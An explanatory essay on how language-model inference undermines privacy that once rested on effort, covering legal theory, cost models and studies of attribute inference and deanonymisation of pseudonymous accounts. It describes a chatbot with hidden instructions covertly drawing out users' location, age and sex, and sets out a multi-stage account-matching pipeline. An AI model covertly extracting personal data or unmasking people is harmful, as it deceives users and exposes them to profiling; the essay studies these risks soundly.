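# How Cheap Machine Inference Weakens Privacy Protections That Depended on Effort

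## How effort protected privacy, and what changes when inference is cheap

Practical obscurity is the protection that information has when no rule keeps it secret but it is hard to find, combine or interpret. A divorce file in a county courthouse has this protection because almost nobody asks the clerk for it, though anyone may. So does a pseudonymous forum account whose owner has mentioned a profession in one comment and a home town in another, years apart. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, traces the phrase to a 1989 US Supreme Court case about criminal records.

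Much everyday privacy depends on the effort needed to uncover personal information. That protection is weakened by large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise and reason about new text. Given everything a person has posted, a model can pick out the clues and work out where the person lives, what they earn or who they are. A skilled human investigator would recognise the same clues, and the models do not necessarily do better, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, but they make the work cheaper.

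### Secrecy, legal protection and obscurity

A secret is something that outsiders do not know, such as the contents of a diary nobody else has read. Legal protection works by imposing a duty, as when the law forbids a doctor to pass on a diagnosis, however easy that would be. Obscurity can protect information that is neither concealed nor covered by a duty. Two people in a crowded restaurant will discuss a friend's marriage within earshot of strangers, because the strangers do not know the friend and have little reason to find out more.

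The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger often use the restaurant example. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), they treat obscurity as a matter of degree and complain that American law tends to classify information as either public or private. Most of what people say and do fits neither category. They have told some people about it and would not mind a few more knowing, but they do not expect the whole world to take an interest.

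### Disclosed, observed and inferred information

Suppose a woman writes on a cycling forum that she is a nurse, and the forum's server records that she posts mostly between three and five in the morning. Her job is disclosed information, and her posting times are observed information. A reader who combines them and concludes that she works nights has made an inference, which means working out a fact about a person that the available information does not state. This is called attribute inference when the fact is a trait such as age, location or income, and deanonymisation when it links a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account of the same person.

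Inferred information makes it harder for people to manage their own privacy. The nurse never decided to reveal her working hours and may not know that she has. The conclusion may also be false, since she might simply sleep badly.

Because inferences can be wrong, researchers report their precision and recall. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified. If an investigator looks at 100 pseudonymous accounts that could all in principle be identified, names the owners of only 50, and gets 45 right, precision is 90% (45 of 50) and recall is 45% (45 of 100). A more cautious investigator who names only the 20 most obvious owners, all correctly, has 100% precision and 20% recall. Low recall can still mean that many people are identified, since 20% of 100,000 such accounts is 20,000 people.

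### Costs as unwritten rights

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives the fullest account of how effort used to protect privacy. Its example is bank details and social security numbers in paper court records. A single case could produce thousands of documents, some hundreds of pages long. Anyone who wanted one person's details had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them. The work deterred almost everyone, so no law needed to forbid the search.

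That work limited who was worth investigating, since a searcher needed a strong reason to spend days on one name. It also limited how many people could be investigated at once, because each took up a searcher's time, and it left most of the searching to those who could pay for it. The same was largely true online until recently. Skilled investigators could unmask pseudonymous accounts by hand, but Lermen and colleagues note that they kept that labour for high-value targets.

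Harry Surden, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, thought the protection that effort provides should be described as a kind of right. He drew on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a person's legal right by the duty it places on everyone else to refrain from doing something. Surden reasoned that if the point of a right is to make other people refrain, law is only one way to do that, along with prices, social norms and physical barriers. When society relies on a barrier instead of a law, the person it protects has something that works like a right, which Surden called a structural right.

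Some of these barriers are deliberate, such as a fence or encryption. Surden was more interested in barriers that nobody designed and that exist only because of the current state of technology. He called them latent structural constraints. His example was sequencing a stranger's DNA to learn which diseases they are prone to. In 2007 hardly anyone could afford to do this, so legislators could leave it unregulated. Surden called the constraint fragile even then.

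While such a barrier stands, it can protect better than a law does. A driver can break a legal speed limit and risk a fine, but cannot exceed a limit built into the car's computer. However, a barrier that exists only because a task is difficult or expensive disappears, often abruptly, once the task becomes easy and cheap. Surden compared this to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that no legislature decided on it. He concluded that a new law passed after the barrier has gone can count as continuing an old protection, which is politically easier to defend than creating a new one.

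Surden proposed that policymakers ask what kind of effort a technology reduces, which unwanted behaviour that effort had been holding back, and what else could restrain that behaviour without restricting other behaviour. He did not want the old barriers rebuilt as they were, because effort holds back harmless and useful searches along with harmful ones.

The argument is weakest where it depends on reliance. Society may have relied on the tedium of searching court records, or it may never have thought about it. Surden conceded that it is often unclear which, and he left policymakers to decide whether a given structural right deserves protection. His "right" is therefore a reason for a legislature to consider the question, but a litigant could not win a case with it. He also described these barriers as more or less on or off, which fits a locked computer system better than records that are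 slow to search. Hartzog and Selinger's account is more realistic. As information gets harder to find or interpret, only people who think it worth the effort keep trying, so obscurity makes discovery less likely without ruling it out.

### Four sources of obscurity online

Online, distance and paper matter much less. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, propose that information on the internet is obscure when it lacks one or more of four things that outsiders need in order to discover or understand it:

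- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something ties it to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can make sense of it.

They compare a blog that only invited readers can open, and that search engines do not list, with a Twitter account that anyone can find and read but that shows only a first name and a blurry photo. The blog is almost completely obscure, while the Twitter account is slightly obscure because only some readers will know whose it is or understand its private jokes.

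American courts have mostly considered only whether people could access the information. In *Moreno v. Hanford Sentinel* (2009), a woman sued a newspaper for publishing an unflattering poem about her home town that she had posted on MySpace. The California court held that the poem was not private because anyone with a computer could have read it. Hartzog and Stutzman object that the court ignored whether a search engine could find the poem, whether she had used her real name and whether a stranger would have known which town she meant.

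Machine inference does not affect all four factors equally. It affects access least, because a model cannot draw conclusions from a page the investigator can't open, although it can use anything a careless friend passes along. Low search visibility loses some of its protective effect. In the system that Lermen and colleagues built, a model summarises each person's posts, and the summaries are converted into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar people among thousands or millions of candidates without a shared keyword, though someone must still collect the posts first.

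Inference most affects identification and clarity. Hartzog and Stutzman defined identification as the existence of an "irrefutable" piece of information linking content to a person, but a dozen weak clues can together leave only one plausible candidate. Unclear wording protected people because outsiders lacked the context that insiders share. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing has a lot of context, including professional jargon, regional slang and the name of a local bus route, though it should still not understand a nickname known only to three friends. By this reasoning, the invitation-only blog keeps nearly all its obscurity, while the half-named Twitter account loses much of the little it had. That loss is unfortunate because people use pseudonyms and vague wording when they want to speak in the open.

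### A simple cost model

An investigator profiles someone when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of a successful profile, exceeds the cost of the attempt. The investigator might be a fraudster, an employer or a police force. The relevant cost is the marginal cost of profiling one more person once the method exists.

The numbers in this example are invented. A forum has a million users. Building a profile of one user by hand takes 20 hours at $50 an hour, or $1,000, and succeeds half the time. Software cuts the cost to $10 without improving accuracy.

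| Users | Value of a successful profile | Expected gain per attempt | Worth trying at $1,000? | Worth trying at $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | $500 | $250 | No | Yes |
| 400,000 | $50 | $25 | No | Yes |
| 589,900 | $5 | $2.50 | No | No |

At the old price, the investigator pursues 100 people, which takes one working year of 2,000 hours. Cutting the cost by a factor of 100 raises the number of targets by a factor of about 4,100, to 410,100, because far more people are worth a little to an investigator than are worth a lot. The 400,000 people worth $50 each then account for most of the profit, about $6 million of an expected $8.9 million after costs.

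This result hardly depends on accuracy. If the software succeeded only a quarter of the time, the expected gain from a $50 target would be $12.50, still more than the $10 cost, and the same 410,100 people would be worth trying. Someone with a grudge and $100 to spend could not have paid for a single profile before, and can now buy ten. The $10 figure is plausible, since Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile they gave to an AI agent.

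More attempts produce more errors as well as more successes. If every failed attempt yields a wrong profile instead of no answer, the old method produced about 50 of them and the new one produces about 205,000. The people wrongly described have to live with errors that the investigator can ignore. Surden imagined a small-scale example in which a school principal confiscates an illicit magazine from a student, and a stranger who detects it in the principal's briefcase with a radio-tag reader naturally but wrongly assumes it belongs to the principal.

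### Was obscurity ever a right?

Some lawyers think nothing legally important is being lost. In *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* (2012), Anderson defends the rule in American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that there is no privacy in public. A couple lost a lawsuit under this rule in 1953 after magazines printed a photograph of them embracing at a Los Angeles market. The court held that they had exposed themselves to public view. Anderson argues that scholars who want to soften the rule exaggerate the harm to people's dignity and free thought, and overlook the benefits of exposure. In 2010, for example, a bystander filmed a Seattle police officer punching a teenager during a jaywalking stop. The video drew more than 1.7 million views, and the city reviewed its arrest tactics.

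A more practical objection is that obscurity never stopped anyone who was determined enough. That is true, but it still protected people whom no one badly wanted to find. An essay published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) concedes that competent and determined "data hunters" can always get through, and claims only that effort deters the less committed. In the invented forum, the 100 most valuable targets had no protection at either price. The next 410,000 were protected at the old price, though not by any law, and they lose that protection at the new one.

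Anderson's point about the benefits of exposure is harder to answer, and Surden's remark that effort blocks good searches as well as bad ones gives it some support. But Anderson's argument is narrower than its title. It concerns private citizens who pass on truthful information that someone else has shared in public, and it explicitly excludes government surveillance and stalking. Inferred information fits that description poorly. The nurse on the cycling forum told readers her job but not her hours, and the reader who worked out her hours may have got them wrong.

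## Guessing age, location and income from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, was the first large measurement of how well language models draw conclusions like the one about the nurse. The researchers gave nine models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to guess each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

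The paper opens with a comment about a commute. The writer complains about an intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, mostly in Melbourne. The writer had named no city, and many readers outside Australia would have passed over the phrase, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, guessed Melbourne. The authors invented the comment, basing it closely on real ones, to avoid exposing anyone.

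### How the experiment worked

The test set holds 520 randomly sampled profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the authors read every profile, wrote down each attribute they could work out, and rated every label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been. At hardness 1 the user had simply stated the fact. A user who recalled watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six was at level 2. One who recalled only being in first grade was at level 3, because the reader has to supply the usual age of first-graders. At levels 4 and 5 the labellers could search the web, for instance to place a commenter whose mother used to push him around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. (He was from Athens.)

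The models had less information. They saw the comments and their dates but not the names of the subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, and they had no search engine. Staab and colleagues used one fixed prompt, with no training for the task. It told the model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step and list three guesses for each attribute. An attacker would need only the comments and access to a model, and the researchers found that anonymising tools and the models' own refusals did little to prevent the inferences.

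GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

| Attribute | Form of answer | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 options | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Free text | 41 | 92.7% |
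| Relationship status | 4 options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | Number or range | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 6 options | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 5 brackets | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall accuracy is a little inflated, because sex is the easiest attribute to guess and makes up a quarter of the labels. Without it, accuracy is about 81%. The scoring for age was also generous, since it counted any guess within five years as correct. The location result is the most impressive, because the model had no list of cities to choose from.

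A chatbot can also draw out personal details in conversation. The same researchers simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out its user's location, age and sex. They used GPT-4 for both sides and instructed the simulated users not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, 59.2% of the chatbot's answers were correct. Real people might reveal more or less than the simulated users did.

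### What a profile cost

The two labellers worked about eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours between them. At $20 an hour that comes to $2,240, or about $4.30 per profile. Running GPT-4 on the same profiles cost about $20, or just under 4 cents each. Human labelling therefore cost about 112 times as much, which the paper rounds to 100. The ratio hardly changes if only GPT-4's correct answers are counted, since each cost about 2.2 cents, compared with about $2.10 for each human label.

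The claim that GPT-4 was 240 times faster compares eight copies of the model running side by side with one person doing all the work. The labellers took 112 hours, or 6,720 minutes, and the GPT-4 run took 27.5 minutes, a ratio of 244. A single copy would have needed about 220 minutes, making it roughly 30 times faster than a person. The larger figure still matters to an investigator with a deadline, because starting eight more copies takes seconds, while hiring eight more skilled readers takes weeks. OpenAI's cap on requests per minute limited the speed of the run. Without that cap, the authors estimate that the whole set would take about 20 seconds.

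A real attacker would probably pay less for human labor than this estimate, because they would not rate every label for certainty and difficulty. Even with half the hours, the model would be more than 50 times cheaper. The $20 also excludes the cost of collecting the comments, which came from an existing archive of more than a billion Reddit posts. Collection is getting cheaper too. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes models that are given only a username and look up the account themselves.

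### What the 85.5% leaves out

Human labellers inferred the Reddit users' ages, incomes and other attributes, and nobody checked these labels with the users. If a joke or a lie misled both the labeller and GPT-4 in the same way, the model's wrong answer counted as correct. In a check on about a quarter of the data, labellers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and only seven of the other 24 were serious disagreements. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.7% on the 222 agreed labels, which suggests that some of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels.

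A bigger problem is that the 85.5% figure covers only attributes for which a human reader had found a clue and felt fairly confident about it. The researchers kept only comments from 381 subreddits likely to contain personal details, such as forums for particular cities, for women over 30 or for people managing their debts. Even there, the labellers found an answer for only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible combinations of person and attribute (520 people times eight attributes). The researchers then dropped 118 labels about which the labellers were unsure, which left about two attributes per person. The 85.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the model is wrong about people who left no clue, and an attacker who runs it on a whole forum will include many of them.

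Many of the clues were also easy. Users had stated the fact outright in 26% of the labels (level 1), and another 47% were at level 2, which by the labelling rules took no strong deductive reasoning. GPT-4 also did fairly well on the harder labels, so the result reflects inference as well as reading. For location, age, occupation, place of birth and income combined, it got 85.0% right at level 1, 77.9% at level 3 and 69.2% at level 5, though the last figure rests on very few cases. It did better at level 4 than at level 3, probably because level 4 mostly tests knowledge that humans have to look up, such as where people drink a certain local drink.

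The income figure is weak evidence because it rests on only 40 cases. GPT-4 got 25 of them right, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 76%. When its first guess was wrong, its second was often right, and the two together reached 87% accuracy. It also tended to answer "low income" for people who had no income.

Two further checks support the main result. The comments were old enough for the models to have seen them in training, so the researchers gave the models the beginnings of 720 comments and asked them to continue. The models could not reproduce the rest, except for familiar jokes, web links and similar text. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter authors, half men and half women, from a 2018 competition whose organisers had supplied the labels. It identified the author's gender in 90.2% of cases, compared with 82.2% for the best program built for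 the competition in a similar test.

### Newer models and better evidence

GPT-4's 2023 scores are now dated. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the single prompt with AutoProfiler, a system that uses a language model in four separate roles: planning the next step, downloading posts, extracting personal details from ten posts at a time, and reconciling the new details with the old. They tried it on 220 Twitter accounts. Profiling an account by hand took about an hour, or $30 at their assumed wage. AutoProfiler with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, making it 120 times faster and about 50 times cheaper.

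The $0.59 is about 15 times what Staab and colleagues paid per profile, mainly because the system processed far more text. It took in about 91,000 tokens (word fragments) per account, while the Reddit profiles contained at most about 3,000.

Du and colleagues could check the guesses for 120 of the accounts, which belonged to privacy researchers and PhD students, against personal home pages. GPT-4 got 88% of the attributes right for the researchers and 90% for the students, and a 2026 revision of the paper reports 90% and 91% for GPT-5. These people tweet under their own names and often about their work, so their attributes are easier to guess than those of someone trying to stay anonymous. The other 100 accounts belonged to celebrities, and those guesses were graded by another copy of GPT-4, which may well make the same mistakes as the first.

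The same researchers also ran the system on 250 very active Reddit users and obtained an average of 86 attributes per person. More than half concerned sensitive matters such as health and relationships. The number rose with how much someone had written, from about 28 attributes for users with fewer than 300 comments to 99 for those with more than 800.

Du and colleagues ran Staab's single-prompt method with both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 300 artificial users whose comments were written by language models. Accuracy rose from 80.0% with GPT-4 to 84.5% with GPT-5 for location, from 69.4% to 71.9% for age and from 66.7% to 68.4% for income. These gains are small for more than two years of progress, probably in part because many of the remaining errors come from comments that do not contain the answer.

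*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used real Reddit users who had labelled themselves, which the original experiment lacked. Some forums let members display a short tag next to their name, and the researchers took age and sex from these tags and filtered out comments that gave the answer away directly. On the 143 users for whom every method produced an answer, the single prompt, now run on GPT-4o, was right 94.8% of the time. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, but this is still good evidence that the 2023 result was not just two machines and two readers making the same mistakes.

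Du and colleagues had found AutoProfiler clearly better than the single prompt, but in Khan and colleagues' rerun on the artificial users, AutoProfiler scored 88.3% and the single prompt 88.7%. On the real Reddit histories, which ran to hundreds or thousands of comments, AutoProfiler finished profiling only 144 of the 208 users. If these results hold, an attacker gains little from the more expensive system, and the lower cost estimates are the relevant ones.

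### Guessing from advertisements

People have less control over the ads a platform shows them than over what they post, and those ads reflect what the platform has learned about them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could infer people's traits from their ads. In the study, 891 Australian volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Facebook ads, about 435,000 in all. Ordinary coupon finders and ad blockers have the permissions to collect the same data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, described each ad, summarized each browsing session and then guessed the person's traits from the summaries. By the paper's estimate, the model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than human annotators.

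They report that the model beat guesses based on the Australian census and election surveys for nearly every trait. But the volunteers were not typical Australians. Only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, for example, so a baseline that always gave that answer was correct 3% of the time. A stricter baseline always gives the most common answer among the volunteers.

| Trait | Model correct | Most common answer every time |
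|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Education | 44.9% | 42.0% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 37.1% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 16.5% |

By this standard, the ads revealed a good deal about age and something about gender. The model's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. The model showed almost no gain for education and party preference, but it was better than a constant answer at finding people in the smaller groups, so the ads carry some signal.

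Income remained hard to guess. Chen and colleagues report that the income guesses were off by 2.73 brackets on average, compared with 4.06 for random draws from the census. But choosing the census's most common bracket every time was off by only 3.07, so the comparison with random draws makes the signal look stronger than it is. Stronger models did not solve the problem. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 placed 11% of people in the right income bracket and human annotators placed 8.5%. Staab's much higher figure came from a test that used five wide brackets and people who had been discussing their money.

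### Can AI infer everything from anything?

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) rejects the belief, encouraged by results like these, that AI can infer any fact about a person from any data. Most privacy laws give extra protection to certain kinds of data, such as health records. If AI can infer health just as well from shopping habits or mouse clicks, these categories seem pointless, and some scholars conclude that the law should abandon them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call that conclusion privacy nihilism and think it rests on a gullible reading of the research.

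Critics object that many studies force a complicated concept onto data that happen to be easy to get, a practice they call conceptual overfitting. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their Instagram photos. A clinician would use the questionnaire as one piece of evidence alongside interviews and medical history. The model learned to predict questionnaire scores, but the researchers presented this as detecting markers of depression.

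They are equally sceptical of accuracy scores, because nobody can say whether 72% is enough to claim that a model detects political views from faces. The cut-off between a positive and a negative result is also a choice. If a model gives someone an 80% probability of belonging to a group, a cut-off of 79% puts them in it and a cut-off of 81% leaves them out.

The criticism applies much more to some of the evidence here than to the rest. A mention of a hook turn suggests Melbourne, and anyone can check that connection. Engelmann and Nissenbaum distinguish this sort of detective work from the grander claims. Location and age are also facts that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The race labels in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), however, came from two trained annotators who judged each user mainly by how they looked in selfies,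 with a third settling disagreements. A model that scores well on such labels can predict how strangers would classify a person, which may differ from how the person would classify themselves.

The argument is a good defence of legal categories, but it is less reassuring for the people profiled, because companies act on inferences without a sound explanation for them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of American insurers setting premiums partly by credit score, based on a correlation.

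### When the guess is wrong

Errors add up quickly when a profile has several parts. At GPT-4's 2023 accuracy rates, a profile would have location, age and income all correct only 42% of the time (0.862 × 0.783 × 0.625), if the errors are independent. The problem is worse when a model bases one guess on another, such as deriving income from a guessed occupation.

Models are much more likely to guess some people's traits correctly than others'. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) includes a test in which models guess an author's race from the text of a post. Claude, the only model that answered often enough to be scored, was right 79% of the time, but always guessing White would have done as well because 79% of the authors were White. It correctly identified 96% of the White authors and did about as well as chance on everyone else.

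Current models also tend to draw conclusions that the evidence does not support. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models, including DeepSeek-v4-pro and Gemini-3-flash, did this for 150 constructed personas. The rate was 44.8% for personas who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who defied one. Stereotyping explains only part of this, because most of the unsupported conclusions in both groups were fabrications.

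A model's confidence and explanations may not help an investigator spot its errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of three texts by writers of known age, found that six leading models misjudged ages, that their confidence was badly calibrated, and that asking them to explain their answers did not correct the mistakes. People are not reliable checkers either. Khan and colleagues showed two annotators sets of posts and asked whether each set supported a given conclusion about the writer. The annotators said yes for 85% of the sets that the researchers' system had cited as evidence, but also for 33% of sets picked at random.

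*Through Their Eyes* (2025) reports interviews about inferences from social media videos, in which one group of participants dismissed wrong guesses as irrelevant to their privacy. That is reasonable if the only consequence is a badly chosen advertisement, but less so if the guess reaches someone who makes decisions about the person. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer traits from the questions people ask, warns that other systems may store and act on such guesses in profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of.

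Correcting a wrong inference can also require a person to give up some privacy. Suppose a letting agent uses software to analyze an applicant's old forum posts, and it wrongly infers that she earns very little. She would first have to find out that the guess exists, and then she could disprove it only by showing the agent her payslips.

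## Naming the people behind pseudonymous accounts

The letting agent had to know which account was the applicant's to analyse her old forum posts. Deanonymisation can link an account to a person using the same traits that models infer from posts. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues, a team from ETH Zurich and the AI company Anthropic, reported how often language models succeed at this and what it costs.

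### Matching tables of data

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth are together enough to single out about 87% of people in the United States. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 birth years make 58,400 combinations, far more than the number of residents in a typical ZIP code, so most residents have a combination to themselves. Sweeney had already identified people in a Massachusetts hospital database that had no names in it by matching these facts to the public voter list, which did include names.

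*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that taste in films can identify people as well as demographic facts can. Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, replacing their names with numbers. Netflix told customers that they probably could not reliably find themselves in the data, even if they knew all their own ratings.

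The attacker in this study knows a few films that the target has rated, along with rough scores and dates. A program compares these with every record in the data, giving more weight to rarely watched films because thousands of people have rated any blockbuster. It accepts the best match only if that record scores much higher than the second best. With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates up to two weeks off, the method singled out 99% of records. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days.

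Those percentages come from simulations that drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. To try a real attack, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix data and found two of those users in it. Both matches were extremely strong, and one exposed a person's apparent political and religious views. The researchers kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms of use, and warned that it could not be used to estimate how many IMDb users were identifiable.

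Sweeney's method and the Netflix attack both needed structured data, meaning tables where each column holds one kind of fact. Forum comments aren't organized that way. Someone also had to write a program for each new data set, and language models have removed much of that work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents plain-language instructions to repeat the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given only two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The original method found it 56.0% to 60.2% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it tolerated. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the original method, at 53.3%.

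### Finding names on the open web

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose real names they knew. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web for the person. The agent named 226 users correctly, a recall of 67%, at 90% precision. That implies about 25 wrong names and about 87 users it did not name. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

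The agent identified a smaller share of people in two small tests on Reddit. Of 25 academics, it identified 13 and gave wrong names for five. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice about software jobs, it identified nine and gave a wrong name for one. Academics write about narrow research topics on which they have also published under their own names. Many of the career posts could have come from any programmer once the direct identifiers were gone.

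Some chatbots refuse when someone openly asks them to identify an account's owner. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, a news report on the study, includes a trial in which GPT-5 Pro and Claude declined to look for the owner of a gaming profile. DeepSeek and Manus tried but found nothing useful. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will offer much protection, because summarising, searching and comparing profiles are ordinary uses of a language model.

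### How the matching system works

An open-web search makes it hard to study what determines success, because nobody knows how many people the agent could have confused with the target. The researchers therefore built a second test with a fixed list of candidates. They took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and tried to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000 active ones. They knew the correct matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. The researchers removed those links before the test.

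The system works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model condenses everything a person has posted into a short biography.
2. Search: software compares the biographies by overall similarity and shortlists the 100 closest candidates for each target.
3. Reason: a model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model then checks the pick.
4. Calibrate: the system gives each match a confidence score and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

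The search stage saves computation by producing shortlists, which cut the number of detailed comparisons from about 88 million (987 people against 89,000 accounts) to fewer than 100,000. The calibration stage lets an attacker trade recall for precision by raising the threshold.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
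| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. Similarity search alone often put the right account on the shortlist but was poor at separating good matches from bad ones. The later stages made the most difference at 99% precision, where they raised recall tenfold.

The 0.1% is a weak baseline because the Netflix method was designed to compare two lists of ratings of the same films. To apply it here, the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and a LinkedIn profile and a set of forum comments rarely mention the same ones.

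The 45.1% recall is also uncertain. Only four or five mistakes are allowed, so one or two more confident errors would raise the threshold and lower recall. In a separate analysis of pool size, the same paper reports 33.0% for the full pool at 99% precision. At 90% precision, the two analyses give similar results, 54.2% and 55.2%, so that figure is more reliable.

### Larger pools of candidates

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the target. At 90% precision, the full system's recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Across all the pool sizes tested, from ten candidates upwards, each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points. With similarity search alone, recall fell by about 14 points each time.

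If the same trend continued, the full system would find about 45% of people among one million candidates and 27% among 100 million. The first pool is about 11 times the size of the largest one tested, and the second is more than 1,100 times the size. The projection for 100 million is weakly supported because it extends a straight line drawn through only a handful of points. Lermen and colleagues made a similar projection for Reddit users, about 35% among one million candidates, and warned readers to allow large margins of error.

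An attacker may not need to search such large pools. Someone who knows the target is a nurse in Leeds, for example, can rule out most candidates before starting.

### How much a person has to write

To measure how much easier people become to identify as they reveal more, the researchers returned to films, studying 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed them in both the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's activity in the main forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts. A model turned the comments into lists of films with estimated ratings and dates, and the system had to match the accounts using only these lists.

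| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Overall recall was only 8.5% at 90% precision, because nearly half the users had just one film in common between their two accounts. The system did best on the heaviest users, who made up 2.5% of the total. The Netflix attack needed far fewer films, but it used exact scores. Reddit users rarely score films, so the model had to estimate scores from their tone.

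People reveal much more when they write about their whole lives. In a third test, the researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two halves separated by a year, then searched for each user's later half among 10,000 candidates. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. The system matched 67.3% of users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The adapted Netflix attack, which could use only the list of forums each person had posted in, matched 0.4% and 0.2%. All these users were fairly prolific, with at least 100 comments in each half.

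### When most targets have no match

In all the matching tests above, the list of candidates included the correct match. An investigator who starts from a pseudonymous account usually cannot be sure of that, and if the owner is not on the list, any name the system gives is wrong. The Netflix data had the same problem because it covered only about one subscriber in eight. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested their program on this case by deleting the target's record, and it usually reported correctly that there was no match.

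Suppose a system gives the right name for 45% of the accounts whose owners are on the list and a wrong name for 5%. For accounts whose owners are not on the list, it gives a name 5% of the time, and that name is always wrong. An investigator runs the system on 10,000 accounts.

| Accounts whose owner is on the list | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
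| 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 100 | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The system performs equally well in every row, with a recall of 45%. Precision falls sharply because fewer accounts have a correct match to find, while the system keeps returning wrong names. A precision of 90% measured on people who all have a match is therefore a poor guide to precision in a broad search of strangers' accounts.

Lermen and colleagues tested this with the split Reddit histories. They added 5,000 users who had no counterpart on the list, measured how often the system named someone anyway, and calculated the precision for different proportions of matchable users. They used simpler versions of the system because the full one ranks all its guesses against one another, which rules out this calculation. They found that an attacker could keep precision at 90% and still identify at least 9% of the matchable users, even if only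 one account in 10,000 had a match.

The attacker in the invented example does worse mainly because the confidence threshold stays fixed. In the researchers' calculation, the threshold rises as matches become rarer, so the system keeps only the most obvious ones. This strategy is realistic, and it works if the system almost never assigns high confidence to a match when the right person is not among the candidates.

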